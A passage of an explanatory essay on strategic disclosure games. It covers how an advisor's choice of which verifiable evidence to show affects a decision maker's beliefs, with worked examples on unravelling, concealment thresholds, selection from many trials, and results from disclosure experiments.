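# How an expert advisor's choice of evidence builds or exploits a decision maker's trust

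## What choice does the advisor face, and what does it mean to trust her?

Strategic disclosure, a field of game theory and information economics, studies what happens when an advisor (most papers call her the sender) holds evidence, a decision maker (the receiver) has to act on it, and the advisor cares which action the decision maker takes. Examples include a salesman and a buyer, a company manager and an investor, and a regulated firm and its regulator. The models are called persuasion games or disclosure games. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom 2008) reviews them as a theory of how sellers use verifiable information to influence what buyers do.

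Suppose a consultant advises a hospital on a new treatment for slow-healing wounds, and the manufacturer pays her a fee if the hospital adopts it. Her file holds forty trial results, some good and some poor, but the hospital's director has time to look at only one. She could bring the best, in which 80 per cent of patients healed. She could bring a typical one, with a healing rate near the file's average of 55 per cent. Or she could bring an unclear one, from a trial whose patients were also taking a second drug, so either treatment might have contributed to the healing. All of these results are genuine, but how the director should interpret the one he sees depends on why she chose it, which he cannot learn from the result itself.

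### The parts of the model

The *state* is the unknown fact that determines which action is best for the decision maker, here how well the treatment works. The consultant doesn't have to know it exactly, but she knows more about it than the director does because of her forty trials. *Payoffs* are numbers that rank the possible outcomes for each person. The director's payoff depends on the state and on his action, since adopting a good treatment helps his patients and adopting a useless one wastes money. In the simplest version, the consultant's payoff depends only on his action, and she wants him to adopt the treatment regardless of the trial results.

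*Verifiable evidence* is evidence that the advisor can withhold but cannot forge. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives as examples the weight of a diamond, the number of oranges in a box, and a doctor's class standing at medical school. A doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world is not verifiable evidence because it is too vague to check. Laws against false advertising, warranties, and product demonstrations can all keep evidence truthful.

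*Bayes' rule* is the arithmetic for revising a probability given new evidence. Suppose the director gives even odds that the treatment works, and a trial has a good result 80 per cent of the time if the treatment works and 40 per cent of the time if it does not. If he saw a trial picked at random, a good result would raise his probability to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4), or two thirds. But the consultant chooses which trial he sees, so he should instead use the chances that she would show him a good result in each case. If she could always find one good trial to show him, whether or not the treatment works, seeing it should leave his probability at one half.

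An *equilibrium* is a pair of strategies and a set of beliefs that meet three conditions. The advisor does the best she can given how the decision maker reacts, whether or not that means being candid. He does the best he can given his beliefs, and those beliefs follow from her strategy by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. It does not apply to a report she never makes in equilibrium, so the theorist has to specify separately what he would believe if he received one.

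Verifiable evidence differs from *cheap talk*, which means claims that cost nothing to make and that nobody can check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* observes that most theoretical work on direct communication studies one or the other. *Learning from Experts* (Valsecchi, 2018) sets out the standard model of cheap talk, from Crawford and Sobel (1982). An expert sees the state exactly, as a number between 0 and 1, and may send any message to a decision maker whose ideal action always differs from hers. She cannot fully reveal the state in equilibrium, because if he believed precise claims she would shade them. At most, she can credibly reveal which of a few intervals the state lies in. If every state is equally likely, each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from its ideal action, and she wants an action just 1/20 higher than his, the most she can convey is whether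 the state lies between 0 and 2/15, between 2/15 and 7/15, or above that. High claims are the least precise because they are the ones she is tempted to make. There is also always a "babbling" equilibrium, in which her messages carry no information and he ignores them. Words alone can achieve nothing more than this for the consultant, who wants adoption in every state, because if some wording produced adoption, she would always use it. She can convey more with a trial report that she cannot forge.

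### Believing her honest and relying on her evidence

In ordinary speech, trusting an advisor can mean believing she is honest or acting on what she provides. The theory requires both ideas and a clear distinction between them. *Trust as belief in honesty* is the probability the decision maker assigns to her being honest, meaning that she would show him an accurate picture even if doing so left her worse off. Many papers call this her reputation. *Trust as reliance* is how much his action changes in response to the evidence he sees.

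The director's trust in an advisor and the effect of her evidence on his opinion usually rise and fall together, but not always. He may be quite sure that the manufacturer's consultant would hide a bad result if she could, but if she shows him an audited trial with two thousand patients, he should still revise his opinion. Conversely, if the hospital's own pharmacist, whose honesty he has never doubted, brings him a trial with twelve patients, he may believe every word and still hardly change his mind.

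Grossman's model is a case of the first kind. The seller is a monopolist who wants the highest price he can get, and he has never dealt with the buyer before and never will again. The buyer doesn't talk to other customers. Grossman chose these assumptions to give the seller every reason to keep quiet, yet the buyer still pays exactly what the product is worth to him. The buyer relies on the seller's evidence completely, and this reliance doesn't depend on believing that the seller is honest. So an observer who sees a decision maker follow an advisor's evidence cannot conclude that he thinks well of her.

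### Lying, deceiving and manipulating

None of the consultant's options involves a lie, but at least one can still seem dishonest. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) gives definitions that help explain why. Whether a message is a lie depends only on its accepted meaning and the speaker's beliefs, so we can judge it without knowing anything about the audience. A message that means "the state is one of these" is a lie if the speaker believes the state is none of them. If the true state is on the list along with others, the message is true but not the whole truth.

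Deception does require a view of the audience. A message deceives if some other message was available that would have left the listener's beliefs closer to the truth. Sobel makes "closer" exact. Write μ(m) for the beliefs that message m produces and μ(n) for the beliefs that an alternative n would have produced, where μ(n) gives the truth at least some chance. Then m is deceptive if

μ(m) = p · μ(n) + (1 − p) · ρ

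for some p below 1 and some beliefs ρ that give the true state no chance whatever. In other words, the deceptive message leaves him where the better message would have left him, with a dose of pure error mixed in. Say the treatment does not work. A typical trial would have brought the director to a 60 per cent probability that it fails, and the best trial brings him to 30 per cent. The second belief is an even mixture of the first and of certainty that the treatment works, so p is one half and showing the best trial was deceptive, though every figure in it was correct.

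Under this definition, a lie need not deceive. If everyone knows that letters of recommendation are exaggerated and discounts them accordingly, the lies in them deceive no one. Nor can the advisor deceive a decision maker who ignores her, however wrong his beliefs may be. Deception also need not do harm. Sobel uses the word *damage* only when another message would have led the decision maker to a better choice. If the director would have adopted the treatment after seeing either of two trials, showing him the less accurate one deceives him but does no damage.

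A less strict test would compare what the decision maker believes afterwards with what he believed before, so partial evidence that left him better informed would not count as deception. Sobel rejects this test because it would count messages as deceptive even when they had no influence on anybody's beliefs, and because an advisor might sometimes have no way to avoid deceiving. Under his own definition, she always has at least one option that does not deceive. The US Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive selling, partly agrees with Sobel. Under its guidelines an omission can be deceptive, but the agency also asks whether the practice had a material effect on a consumer who was acting reasonably, which brings in something like damage.

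From here on, *manipulation* means choosing what to show in order to move beliefs away from what the advisor's full evidence supports. This definition compares what she shows with her full evidence, while Sobel's compares it with the other messages she could have sent. The difference matters when she cannot show all of her evidence. If she has time to present only one trial out of forty, even her most faithful choice will leave the director's beliefs some way from where all forty would have taken them. That gap counts as manipulation only if she picks the trial in order to widen it.

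### Why silence can give the advisor away

The theory began with a simpler problem than selection from a large file. In *concealment*, the advisor has one piece of evidence and either shows it or does not. The early results for this case were surprisingly favourable to the decision maker.

Suppose the treatment has a quality grade from 1 to 5, with each grade equally likely. The consultant knows the grade and holds a certificate that proves it. She can show the certificate or say nothing, and her fee rises with the grade that the director expects. If he expects her to say nothing whatever the grade, he learns nothing from her silence and assumes the average, 3. But then a consultant with a 4 or a 5 would do better to show her certificate. Once he expects that, he takes silence to mean 1, 2 or 3, which average 2, so a consultant with a 3 gains by showing hers. He then takes silence to mean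 1 or 2, which average 1.5, so a consultant with a 2 shows hers too. In the end, the director takes silence to mean the worst grade, and the consultant discloses every grade above it. A consultant with a 1 gets the same fee whether she discloses it or not.

Economists call this *unravelling*. The steps are stages of reasoning and need not actually happen one after another. No group of several grades can stay hidden together, because the director would value them all at their average, and the best of them would be worth more than that and would be revealed. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* applies the argument to students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only those above 3.8 report, the silent students average 2.9, so everyone above 2.9 reports. Those still silent then average 2.45, and so on down.

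In Grossman's version, a monopolist sells boxes that each hold between zero and a hundred apples. Buyers can infer that a box labeled "at least six apples" holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written seven. They need no experience of the seller to work this out, only to consider who would gain from printing that label. If buyers reason this way, a law that forces sellers to disclose adds nothing to a law against lying. In other settings, discussed later, vagueness can serve an advisor better.

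Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman on commission who holds several pieces of data and may report or conceal any of them but may not misreport. In one equilibrium, the buyer ignores whatever he hears, so the salesman tells him nothing. Milgrom ruled this out by requiring the buyer to act on any relevant report he receives. In every remaining equilibrium, the buyer adopts what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything withheld is as bad as it could be. Because of this distrust, the salesman does best to disclose everything that bears on the purchase.

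The result holds only if showing the evidence is free and the decision maker considers why the advisor is silent. Smith's lecture also covers the case in which disclosure costs the advisor an amount c, so she speaks only if the gain over silence covers the cost. With quality spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a cost of 0.1, she stays silent about everything below 0.2. A *naive* decision maker, who takes what he sees at face value without asking why she chose it, would keep assuming grade 3 when he heard nothing, so an advisor with a 1 or 2 could hide it indefinitely by staying silent.

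He must also know that she has something to show. Milgrom was candid about this. His model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", and he remarked that one might instead let the amount of data be random and impossible to check. He left that unexplored. (He did look at a buyer who can take in only some of the data, in which case the salesman picks out the most favourable items, a problem that belongs with selection from a large pool.)

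### When the advisor may have nothing to show

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why company managers often withhold forecasts whose release would move the share price. Releasing them would not change the company's later earnings, so managers cannot use the usual excuse of protecting trade secrets. The paper's best-known explanation is that a manager may have no forecast and cannot prove that he has none, so silence no longer shows that he is hiding bad news. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* explains that sellers with bad enough news can stay silent because buyers cannot tell them apart from sellers who have no news.

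To see how much the consultant can hide, suppose the treatment's quality is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Half the time she has proof of the quality, and the rest of the time she knows no more than the director. Her fee again equals the quality he expects. Since silence earns her the same fee whatever she is hiding, she will show her proof if the quality is above some cutoff T and withhold it if the quality is below T.

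Silence can now come about in two ways:

- She has no proof. This has probability 1/2, and the average quality is then 1/2.
- She has proof of a quality below T. This has probability T/2, and the average quality is then T/2.

The director weighs the averages by their probabilities, so on hearing nothing he expects

(1/2 · 1/2 + T/2 · T/2) / (1/2 + T/2) = (1 + T²) / (2(1 + T)).

At the cutoff she must be indifferent between showing T and keeping quiet. If silence paid more than T she would hide a little more, and if it paid less she would hide a little less. *The Kind of Silence* (2022) states the same condition for a firm and its market: the value at the threshold equals the market's expectation when no announcement comes. Setting T equal to the expression above gives 2T + 2T² = 1 + T², or

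T² + 2T − 1 = 0,

and the positive solution is T = √2 − 1, about 0.41. She discloses anything better and buries anything worse. Smith proves that there is exactly one such cutoff and that it always lies below the average quality. He adds that the director's belief after silence is the lowest that any policy of disclosure on her part could justify. He is as suspicious as he can consistently be, and she still gets away with hiding two fifths of what she might have had to show.

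The consultant loses when she has no proof. Her treatment is then worth 0.5 on average, but the director credits her with only 0.41, even though her silence is honest. She gains when she is hiding something, because the quality then averages about 0.21 and the director still credits her with 0.41. When she has proof of a quality above the cutoff, she receives exactly what her evidence is worth.

The cutoff T depends on how often the advisor has evidence. If she has it with probability q, the same calculation gives T = s / (1 + s), where s is the square root of 1 − q.

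| Chance that she has evidence | Cutoff, and also his estimate after silence | Share of silences that hide something |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.49 | 5% |
| 50% | 0.41 | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 90% |

As it becomes nearly certain that the advisor has evidence, the cutoff falls towards zero and unravelling returns. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) gives the general reason, which is that for any given cutoff, her silence is more likely to be concealment when she is more likely to have information. The cutoff falls slowly, though. In the last row, even a one per cent chance that she has no evidence lets her conceal the worst 9 per cent of qualities.

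Concealment of this kind is deception in Sobel's sense, and he uses such a case to show that deception can survive among people who make no mistakes. When a consultant with proof of 0.2 says nothing, the director believes 0.41. She has not lied, and he has reasoned correctly, because 0.41 is the right average over all the silences he meets. Her silence is also manipulation, because it keeps him from the belief her evidence supports. A decision maker who reasons perfectly will be right on average but can still be misled in a particular case.

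Smith thinks the model suits drug companies, whose clinical trials produce checkable results at times outsiders cannot predict. He has good reason to be more doubtful about earnings forecasts, since a firm almost certainly has some idea of its own earnings. Managers also volunteer bad news quite often, and Smith cites work by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma which found that models of this kind cannot account for how often they do so. A manager who will face the same investors next year may want to be known as forthcoming, a motive that a model of a single encounter cannot include.

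Dye's advisor has one piece of evidence or none. The decision maker's problem is harder when the advisor may have many pieces, and Jiang (2019) gives an extreme example in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*. A new hedge fund trades with its own money for a while before it opens to outside investors, who do not know when that period began. The manager can cut early losses from the record and present only the recent months without misreporting anything. However long a record she presents, a longer one may exist, so no disclosure can settle the investors' doubts. The hospital director is in the same position if nobody has told him that the consultant's file holds forty trials.

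## How much can a decision maker learn from the advisor's most favourable evidence?

Suppose the director now learns that the consultant has forty trials on file and may show him only one. Silence no longer protects her, because he knows she has something to show. She will show him a trial, and if she cares only about her fee, she will choose the one with the best result. He then has to decide how much he can learn from the best of forty results.

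### Discounting the best of many

The standard model of how an advisor chooses which evidence to show comes from Milgrom's 1981 paper on the commissioned salesman. The advisor sees N *signals*, which are items of evidence that tend to be higher when the state is better, and she can show at most K of them. In equilibrium she shows the K highest. The decision maker expects this and assumes that no signal she withheld is better than the worst one she showed. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment based on a version of this model in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, and their numbers make a convenient example.

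Say that the treatment either works or does not, with even odds, and that each trial earns a grade from A to D with these chances:

| Grade | If the treatment works | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 10% |
| B | 25% | 20% |
| C | 20% | 25% |
| D | 10% | 45% |

If the file held a single trial and it earned an A, the director's belief that the treatment works would rise to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or 0.82. With N trials, he should ask how often a file of that size contains at least one A. The chance that it contains none is 0.55ᴺ if the treatment works and 0.9ᴺ if it does not, so after seeing an A he should believe

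(1 − 0.55ᴺ) / ((1 − 0.55ᴺ) + (1 − 0.9ᴺ)).

With ten trials, an effective treatment almost always produces at least one A, but a useless one does so 65 per cent of the time, so the director's belief that the treatment works should rise only from 0.50 to 0.60. With fifty trials, it should stay at 0.50. The consultant's forty trials are hardly more informative than fifty, since a useless treatment would still give her an A to show 98.5 per cent of the time. A naive director's belief would be 0.82 in all three cases.

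Although the director discounts the consultant's A so heavily, she has no reason to show him anything else, because a B would leave him more doubtful. Showing the best is therefore an equilibrium, but not the only one. For example, if the director took any trial as proof that the treatment fails, the consultant would show him none, and he would never see anything that contradicted his rule. Farina and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring the decision maker to respond more favourably to more favourable evidence. Every equilibrium that meets this requirement has the same outcome as the one in which the consultant shows the K best. The requirement also fits how people behave. In 90 per cent of the comparisons that the experiment allowed, better evidence produced a higher average response.

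### Why a larger file can help him at first

It would be natural to suppose that every trial added to the file makes the best one less useful. Farina and colleagues measure informativeness as the correlation between the state and the decision maker's action, which is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if his action always matches the state. For a director who sees only the best trial and discounts it correctly, the grades above give these figures:

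| Trials in the file | Belief after an A | Belief after a B | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 0.50 | almost 0 | 0.05 |

As the file grows, a consultant with a useless treatment finds an A more often and so looks like a consultant with a good one. Farina and colleagues call this the *imitation effect*, and it makes an A less informative. The B she has to show if she finds no A also becomes more damaging, which they call the *revelation effect*. A B from a file of one is mildly good news, but a B from a file of four is bad news, because a treatment that works would have produced at least one A 91 per cent of the time. A B from a file of ten nearly proves that the treatment fails.

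With up to four trials, the revelation effect is the stronger of the two. Beyond four, Bs become too rare to help much, and with fifty trials the director sees an A whatever the truth is. If the signals can take only a fixed number of values, informativeness eventually falls to zero as N grows.

Letting the advisor show more signals from the same file always helps the decision maker, since the three best results include the single best. If he could see the best three of ten signals, informativeness would be 0.85, compared with 0.45 for the best one alone. It would be 0.70 if he saw every signal in a file of three, and only 0.24 if he saw the best three of fifty.

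### When the best result is better than a random one

An A is a ceiling, and once every file contains one, the best trial cannot set a good treatment apart from a bad one. Other evidence has no ceiling, or none that anyone reaches. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2017), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, ask whether a person who may see only one such result should prefer a random one or the best of k, given that he knows k and knows that someone has done the choosing. In their model a result equals the true effect plus noise,

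x = θ + ε,

where the effect θ is either high or low. The decision maker accepts or rejects, and he can err by accepting when the effect is low (a false positive) or rejecting when it is high (a false negative).

Picking the best of k draws inflates the result, but a decision maker who knows k can subtract the average inflation. The remaining error depends on how much the inflation varies from case to case. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the best of ten draws is too high by 1.54 on average, but its standard deviation is only 0.59, so after the correction it is a more precise guide than a random draw. The normal distribution has a thin upper tail, so the highest of ten usually falls within a narrow range. Exponential noise has a thicker upper tail, so the highest of ten is sometimes an extreme outlier. Its standard deviation is 1.24, against 1 for a single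 draw, which makes it less precise than a random draw even after the correction.

Let F(ε) be the probability that the noise falls below ε. Di Tillio and colleagues show that the best of k results is better than a random result for every such decision maker, and improves as k grows, if and only if −log(−log F) is convex, meaning that it never bends downwards. Roughly, the upper tail of the noise must be no thicker, and the lower tail no thinner, than in the Gumbel distribution, for which the function is a straight line. Normal noise meets the condition and exponential noise fails it everywhere. Uniform noise, which is equally likely to take any value within fixed limits, meets it in only part of its range. With uniform noise, a decision maker who worries mainly about false positives sets a high bar and gains from selection, but one who worries mainly about false negatives sets a low bar and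 can lose.

The version that Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) published under the same title extends the comparison from the single best result to the several best. Its general condition concerns the *reverse hazard rate*, which is the density of the data at a value divided by the probability that an observation falls below that value. The analysis also applies to auctions, where the winning bids are the highest of many and, under plausible conditions, carry less information when more people bid.

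With normal noise, selection helps even when it is extreme. As the file size k grows without limit, a single hand-picked result identifies the state exactly, although Di Tillio and colleagues warn that this happens extremely slowly. With letter grades, the same growth destroys all the information. So the director needs to know both the size of the file and whether the result in front of him could have been much better.

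These favourable findings compare one chosen result with one random result. The decision maker would always learn at least as much from seeing all k results the advisor chose from. The findings also assume that he knows k, and uncertainty about it tends to hurt him. If he doesn't suspect selection, he will accept too often, but the net harm can be small or even zero. Di Tillio and colleagues describe a case in which he expects a random result but gets the better of two, the noise is symmetric, and he began exactly undecided. The harm from additional false positives then equals the benefit from fewer false negatives.

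The advisor may not gain from selection either. Suppose she pays for each additional trial and the noise follows the Gumbel distribution. The director expects her to run the extra trials and discounts her evidence accordingly, so the chance of acceptance does not change and she loses what she paid for them. She would do better to commit in advance to running only one trial. If the noise has a thicker upper tail, selection is mild and the director leans strongly towards rejection, selection harms both of them. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, study an advisor who can run several experiments and show only some of the results. If the decision maker is uncertain enough about how many experiments the advisor can run, and the advisor would be tempted to select after running the experiment she would ideally have committed to, no equilibrium gives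 her as much as commitment would.

For clinical trials, the effect of selection also depends on the stage at which it happens. *Persuasion Bias in Science* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017) uses a simplified model, in which outcomes take two values, to compare three ways a researcher with private information can favour her treatment. She can run the trial on people who will respond well, give the treatment to the patients who were healthier to begin with, or run several trials and report the best. When the evaluator demands strong evidence, he is worse off if she chooses the sample or the report, but better off if she chooses who gets the treatment, because her knowledge of the patients can remove some of the noise from the comparison between the groups.

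That last finding depends on an evaluator who knows how to interpret the evidence, and real readers often do not. *Persuasion Bias in Science* cites work by Schulz and colleagues, who found treatment effects about 40 per cent larger in trials that failed to conceal from the investigators which group the next patient would join. Some investigators held sealed envelopes up to the light to see the assignment. The paper also cites a study by Allcott of 111 trials of an energy-saving programme in the United States, with more than eight million participants. The sponsor tended to start where the programme would have the most impact, so results from the first ten sites substantially overstated its effect at the next 101. The large number of participants did not correct this error.

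### Evidence that passes along a chain

So far, one advisor has drawn on one pool of evidence. *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (Antić and Pei, 2026) studies evidence that each person hands to the next. Parents tell their children stories about whether hard work pays, some from their own lives and some heard from their own parents, and managers do the same with new staff. In the model, each person has one new experience, inherits a set of stories with probability δ, decides how hard to work, and then chooses which stories to pass on. People can pass on as many of their stories as they like but cannot invent any. They all want their successors to work hard, whether or not hard work pays.

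Antić and Pei prove that less evidence gets through as δ rises, even though fewer stories go missing by accident. As δ approaches one, people suppress every kind of story except the most favourable.

A story affects the listener's odds that hard work pays (the probability that it does divided by the probability that it does not) in two ways. First, the story multiplies the odds by its *likelihood ratio*, which is the chance of such an experience if hard work pays divided by the chance if it does not. Second, an additional story implies an additional stretch of time, before or after it, in which people may have had bad experiences and kept quiet about them. That stretch is likely to contain more of these unreported experiences if hard work does not pay.

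The trial grades can stand in for the stories. An A has a likelihood ratio of 0.45 / 0.10, or 4.5, and a B has 0.25 / 0.20, or 1.25. Suppose people pass on every A and B and drop every C and D. Adding up all the possible numbers of dropped stories in each stretch, one more story multiplies the listener's odds by

likelihood ratio × (1 − 0.7δ) / (1 − 0.3δ),

where 0.7 and 0.3 are the chances that an experience is a C or a D when hard work does not pay and when it does. If δ is 0.3, a B raises the odds by 9 per cent and is worth telling. Once δ passes about 0.43, a B lowers them, so people drop it. Only As then remain, and the listener discounts those too. If δ is 0.99, one more A raises the odds by just 8 per cent, although an A drawn at random would multiply them by 4.5.

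In this model no story can prove that nothing is missing, whereas in Dye's model an advisor who showed her only item had nothing left to hide. The result needs a restriction on equilibria, as Milgrom's did. Antić and Pei assume either that swapping a worse story for a better one makes the successor more optimistic, or that people tell only the stories above some threshold. Without either assumption, there are odd equilibria in which people tell only second-best stories, because everyone takes the very best ones as a sign that a great deal is being hidden.

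### What advisors show in the laboratory

Farina and colleagues tested the selection model on 414 students at Columbia University and New York University. In each round, a computer picked a red or a yellow urn with equal probability. The advisor saw the urn's colour and the letters on N balls drawn from it. The letters had the same chances as the trial grades above, with red as the good state. She could show up to K balls to the decision maker, who then estimated the probability that the urn was red. He earned more, on average, for a more accurate estimate, and she earned more for a higher one. The six treatments combined a K of 1 or 3 with an N equal to K, 10 or 50, and both players knew K and N. Each student took part in one treatment and kept the same role for 30 rounds, with a new randomly drawn partner each round and full feedback afterwards. The analysis uses the last 15 rounds, to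 give the students time to learn.

When advisors had only as many balls as they could show (N = K), they could conceal but not select, and they showed only about two thirds of them. This agrees with earlier experiments, in which unravelling was also incomplete. When advisors had ten or fifty balls to choose from, they used between 95 and 100 per cent of their slots. They had enough good balls to fill the slots, so they did not need to leave any empty to hide bad ones.

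Advisors also chose much as the theory predicts. If an A scores 4 and a D scores 1, a ball picked at random scores 2.5 on average. Advisors who could show one ball averaged 3.63 when they had ten to choose from and 3.61 when they had fifty, compared with 3.83 and 4.00 for perfect selection. Across all treatments, 24 per cent of advisors selected perfectly in all of the last 15 rounds, and 56 per cent did so in at least 12 of them.

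The shortfall came largely from a minority of advisors whom Farina and colleagues call *deception-averse*. These advisors showed their best balls when the urn was red, as everyone else did, but when it was yellow they held back their high letters and often showed their worst. They seem to have disliked creating a false impression with true evidence, which is deception in Sobel's sense. A dislike of lying cannot explain their choices, because lying was impossible in this game. However, they would have made the same choices if they wanted their partner to earn more. A later section covers a separate theory of advisors who care about accuracy for its own sake.

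Among advisors who could show three balls out of ten, the deception-averse earned an average of 32 points a round, while those who played close to equilibrium earned 60. With three out of fifty, the averages were 51 and 65. These differences were worth only about 34 and 17 cents a round. The deception-averse were also few, at 9 and 17 per cent of the advisors in those two treatments, or roughly three people and six. The pattern is more believable because a similar group appeared in all six treatments and under several ways of sorting the advisors.

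Even a few such advisors can make evidence much more informative, as this comparison shows:

| Balls shown, out of balls held | In equilibrium | Given advisors' actual choices | Given actual guesses as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| 1 of 10 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| 1 of 50 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 3 of 10 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| 3 of 50 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.15 |

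The equilibrium column differs slightly from the earlier figures because it is calculated from the balls actually drawn. The middle column gives the informativeness a decision maker would achieve by responding perfectly to how advisors in his treatment behaved. With fifty balls, advisors conveyed far more information than the theory predicts, because deception-averse advisors behaved differently in the two states.

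This helps to explain why experiments on cheap talk usually find that advisors convey more information than predicted in equilibrium, while experiments on verifiable evidence usually find that they convey less. Farina and colleagues point out that in most experiments on verifiable evidence, the theory predicts full disclosure. Any departure from full disclosure can only reduce the information conveyed, so the results can't reveal an honest minority.

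### How far decision makers discount

After a single A, the average guess fell from 0.82 when the advisor had one ball to 0.64 when she had fifty, so decision makers understood that she was choosing what to show. In equilibrium, the right guess with fifty balls is 0.50, which makes them 14 points too optimistic. But the advisors they faced were more honest than in equilibrium. Based on the regression estimates of Farina and colleagues, the best response to what advisors actually did was about 0.55. Roughly a third of the 14-point gap was therefore justified, and the rest was error.

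The same estimates compare evidence of equal quality across treatments. Moving from no selection to a pool of fifty should have lowered guesses by 26 points when advisors could show one ball, and by 43 points when they could show three. Decision makers lowered theirs by 17 and 28 points, about two thirds of the right amount in each case. Because of this shortfall, decision makers who saw three balls out of fifty ended up knowing less than they would have in equilibrium, even though advisors conveyed more than in equilibrium (last column of the table above).

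Decision makers also misjudged silence. When the advisor could have shown her whole sample but showed nothing, their guesses were 10 to 15 points too high. When she showed everything, their guesses were close to correct, from 3 points too low to 5 too high. When she showed selected evidence, they guessed 5 to 12 points too high, so they misread silence and selection about equally badly. Selection caused more error overall because it was more common. Decision makers encountered concealment about a third of the time when N equalled K, whereas with a large pool nearly every message was selected. Farina and colleagues show that a mixture of sophisticated and naive decision makers, in the same proportions throughout, would produce this whole pattern of errors.

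*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) had studied silence alone. In that experiment, too, advisors disclosed good news and withheld bad, and many decision makers were not sceptical enough about what they did not see. Jin and colleagues also asked both sides what they believed. Advisors' expectations of how decision makers would act were accurate on average and closely related to how much they withheld. So advisors who hid bad news were mostly right to expect that decision makers would be too generous. The decision makers' lack of scepticism appeared when they had no repeated feedback, which suggests that experience can reduce it. But the New York students, who saw the truth after every round, were still too optimistic in the second half of the session.

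A decision maker may be too trusting because he misjudges what advisors do, or because he knows what they do but fails to work out what it implies. Degan, Li and Xie (2019), in an experiment also titled *Persuasion Bias in Science*, help distinguish these two explanations by replacing some advisors with robots. Each project consisted of two bins of 50 balls. All the balls in a bin were the same colour, red or blue with equal chance, and each red ball was worth a point, so the project was worth 0, 50 or 100 points. The advisor chose one bin to open, and the decision maker then either took the project or kept a sure payment of 10, 40 or 70 points. In the first 30 rounds the advisor chose without knowing either bin's colour, and in the next 30 she privately learned the colour of one bin before choosing.

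An informed advisor who wants the project to go ahead should open the bin she knows about if it is red, and the other one if it is not. Human advisors did this 84 per cent of the time, and a third of them did it in every round. The robots always did it. If the advisor follows this plan, a red bin means the project is worth 67 points on average, compared with 75 if she chooses blindly. A blue bin means both bins are blue and the project is worth nothing.

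A decision maker offered 70 points should refuse an informed advisor's project even after seeing red, but decision makers took it 46 per cent of the time, whether the advisor was a human or a robot. A decision maker offered 10 points should refuse after seeing blue, but decision makers took the project 43 per cent of the time with human advisors and 37 per cent with robots.

Some of these choices look more reasonable given how the human advisors actually behaved. Because they strayed from the plan in 16 per cent of cases, a blue bin from a human left the project worth about 12 points on average, so choosing it over a sure 10 was reasonable for anyone who didn't mind the risk. A red bin from a human meant about 69 points, so passing up a sure 70 lost only about 1 point on average. The clear mistake was accepting a robot's project after a blue bin, which meant giving up a sure 10 points for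 a project worth nothing, and more than a third of decisions went that way. Still, people became more careful when the robots became informed, with acceptance after blue at the 10-point payment falling from 88 to 37 per cent. With human advisors it fell from 60 to 43 per cent, a change that could be due to chance. The experiment suggests that uncertainty about the advisor's strategy explains part of the excess trust and poor inference explains another part, but with 18 decision makers in each condition, it can't show how much each contributes.

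Decision makers sometimes gained from the manipulation. A decision maker offered a sure payment of 40 points wants the project whenever at least one bin is red, and an informed advisor who follows her plan shows him red in exactly those cases. Degan and colleagues calculate that informed advisors raised decision makers' expected payoffs by about 2 points when the sure payment was 10 and by 3 when it was 40, and lowered them by about 1.5 when it was 70. The theory predicts the direction of all three changes. It was less accurate for advisors. It predicted that being able to manipulate would hurt them when the payment was 70, because a rational decision maker would stop believing them, but they gained because decision makers kept accepting the project. The published version, *An experimental investigation of persuasion through selective disclosure of evidence* (Degan, Li and Xie, 2023), keeps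 both conclusions.

### Would it help to make disclosure compulsory?

Governments often deal with concealment by requiring disclosure, as with hygiene grades in restaurants. Farina and colleagues consider a rule under which the advisor must show exactly K signals. With ten or fifty balls, the rule would change almost nothing, because advisors already showed K signals and would still be free to choose which ones. For example, a consultant required to show one trial would show the same trial as before.

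When N equals K, the rule stops self-interested advisors from hiding low letters. But it also stops deception-averse advisors from hiding high letters when the state is bad, and their silence was informative. On balance, the rule would slightly reduce the informativeness of what advisors convey, by 2 percentage points with one ball and 4 with three.

To account for how decision makers respond, Farina and colleagues simulated the one-ball treatment with the mix of advisors they had observed, of whom 55 per cent were close to equilibrium, 18 per cent were deception-averse and 27 per cent were in between. Informativeness was 0.32 without compulsory disclosure, and it was still 0.32 with it if decision makers responded to each letter as before. It rose to 0.34 if compulsory disclosure also led them to interpret each letter correctly on average, which is plausible because they had handled unselected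 evidence well. Compulsory disclosure would help more if fewer advisors were deception-averse.

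## When will an advisor show representative evidence?

The manufacturer's consultant wants the hospital to adopt the treatment whether or not it works, so she always shows her best trial. Many advisors are less single-minded. Suppose one of the hospital's own surgeons has a hundred trial results and time to show the director only one. Both think the hospital should spend more on the treatment the better it works, but she would always spend somewhat more than he would. If she shows him a freak result, he may spend the wrong amount by her standards as well as his, so she has her own reason to show him a typical one. In the standard model of this situation, that reason is usually too weak to make her do so unless she can commit to a rule in advance.

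### Aiming past the discount

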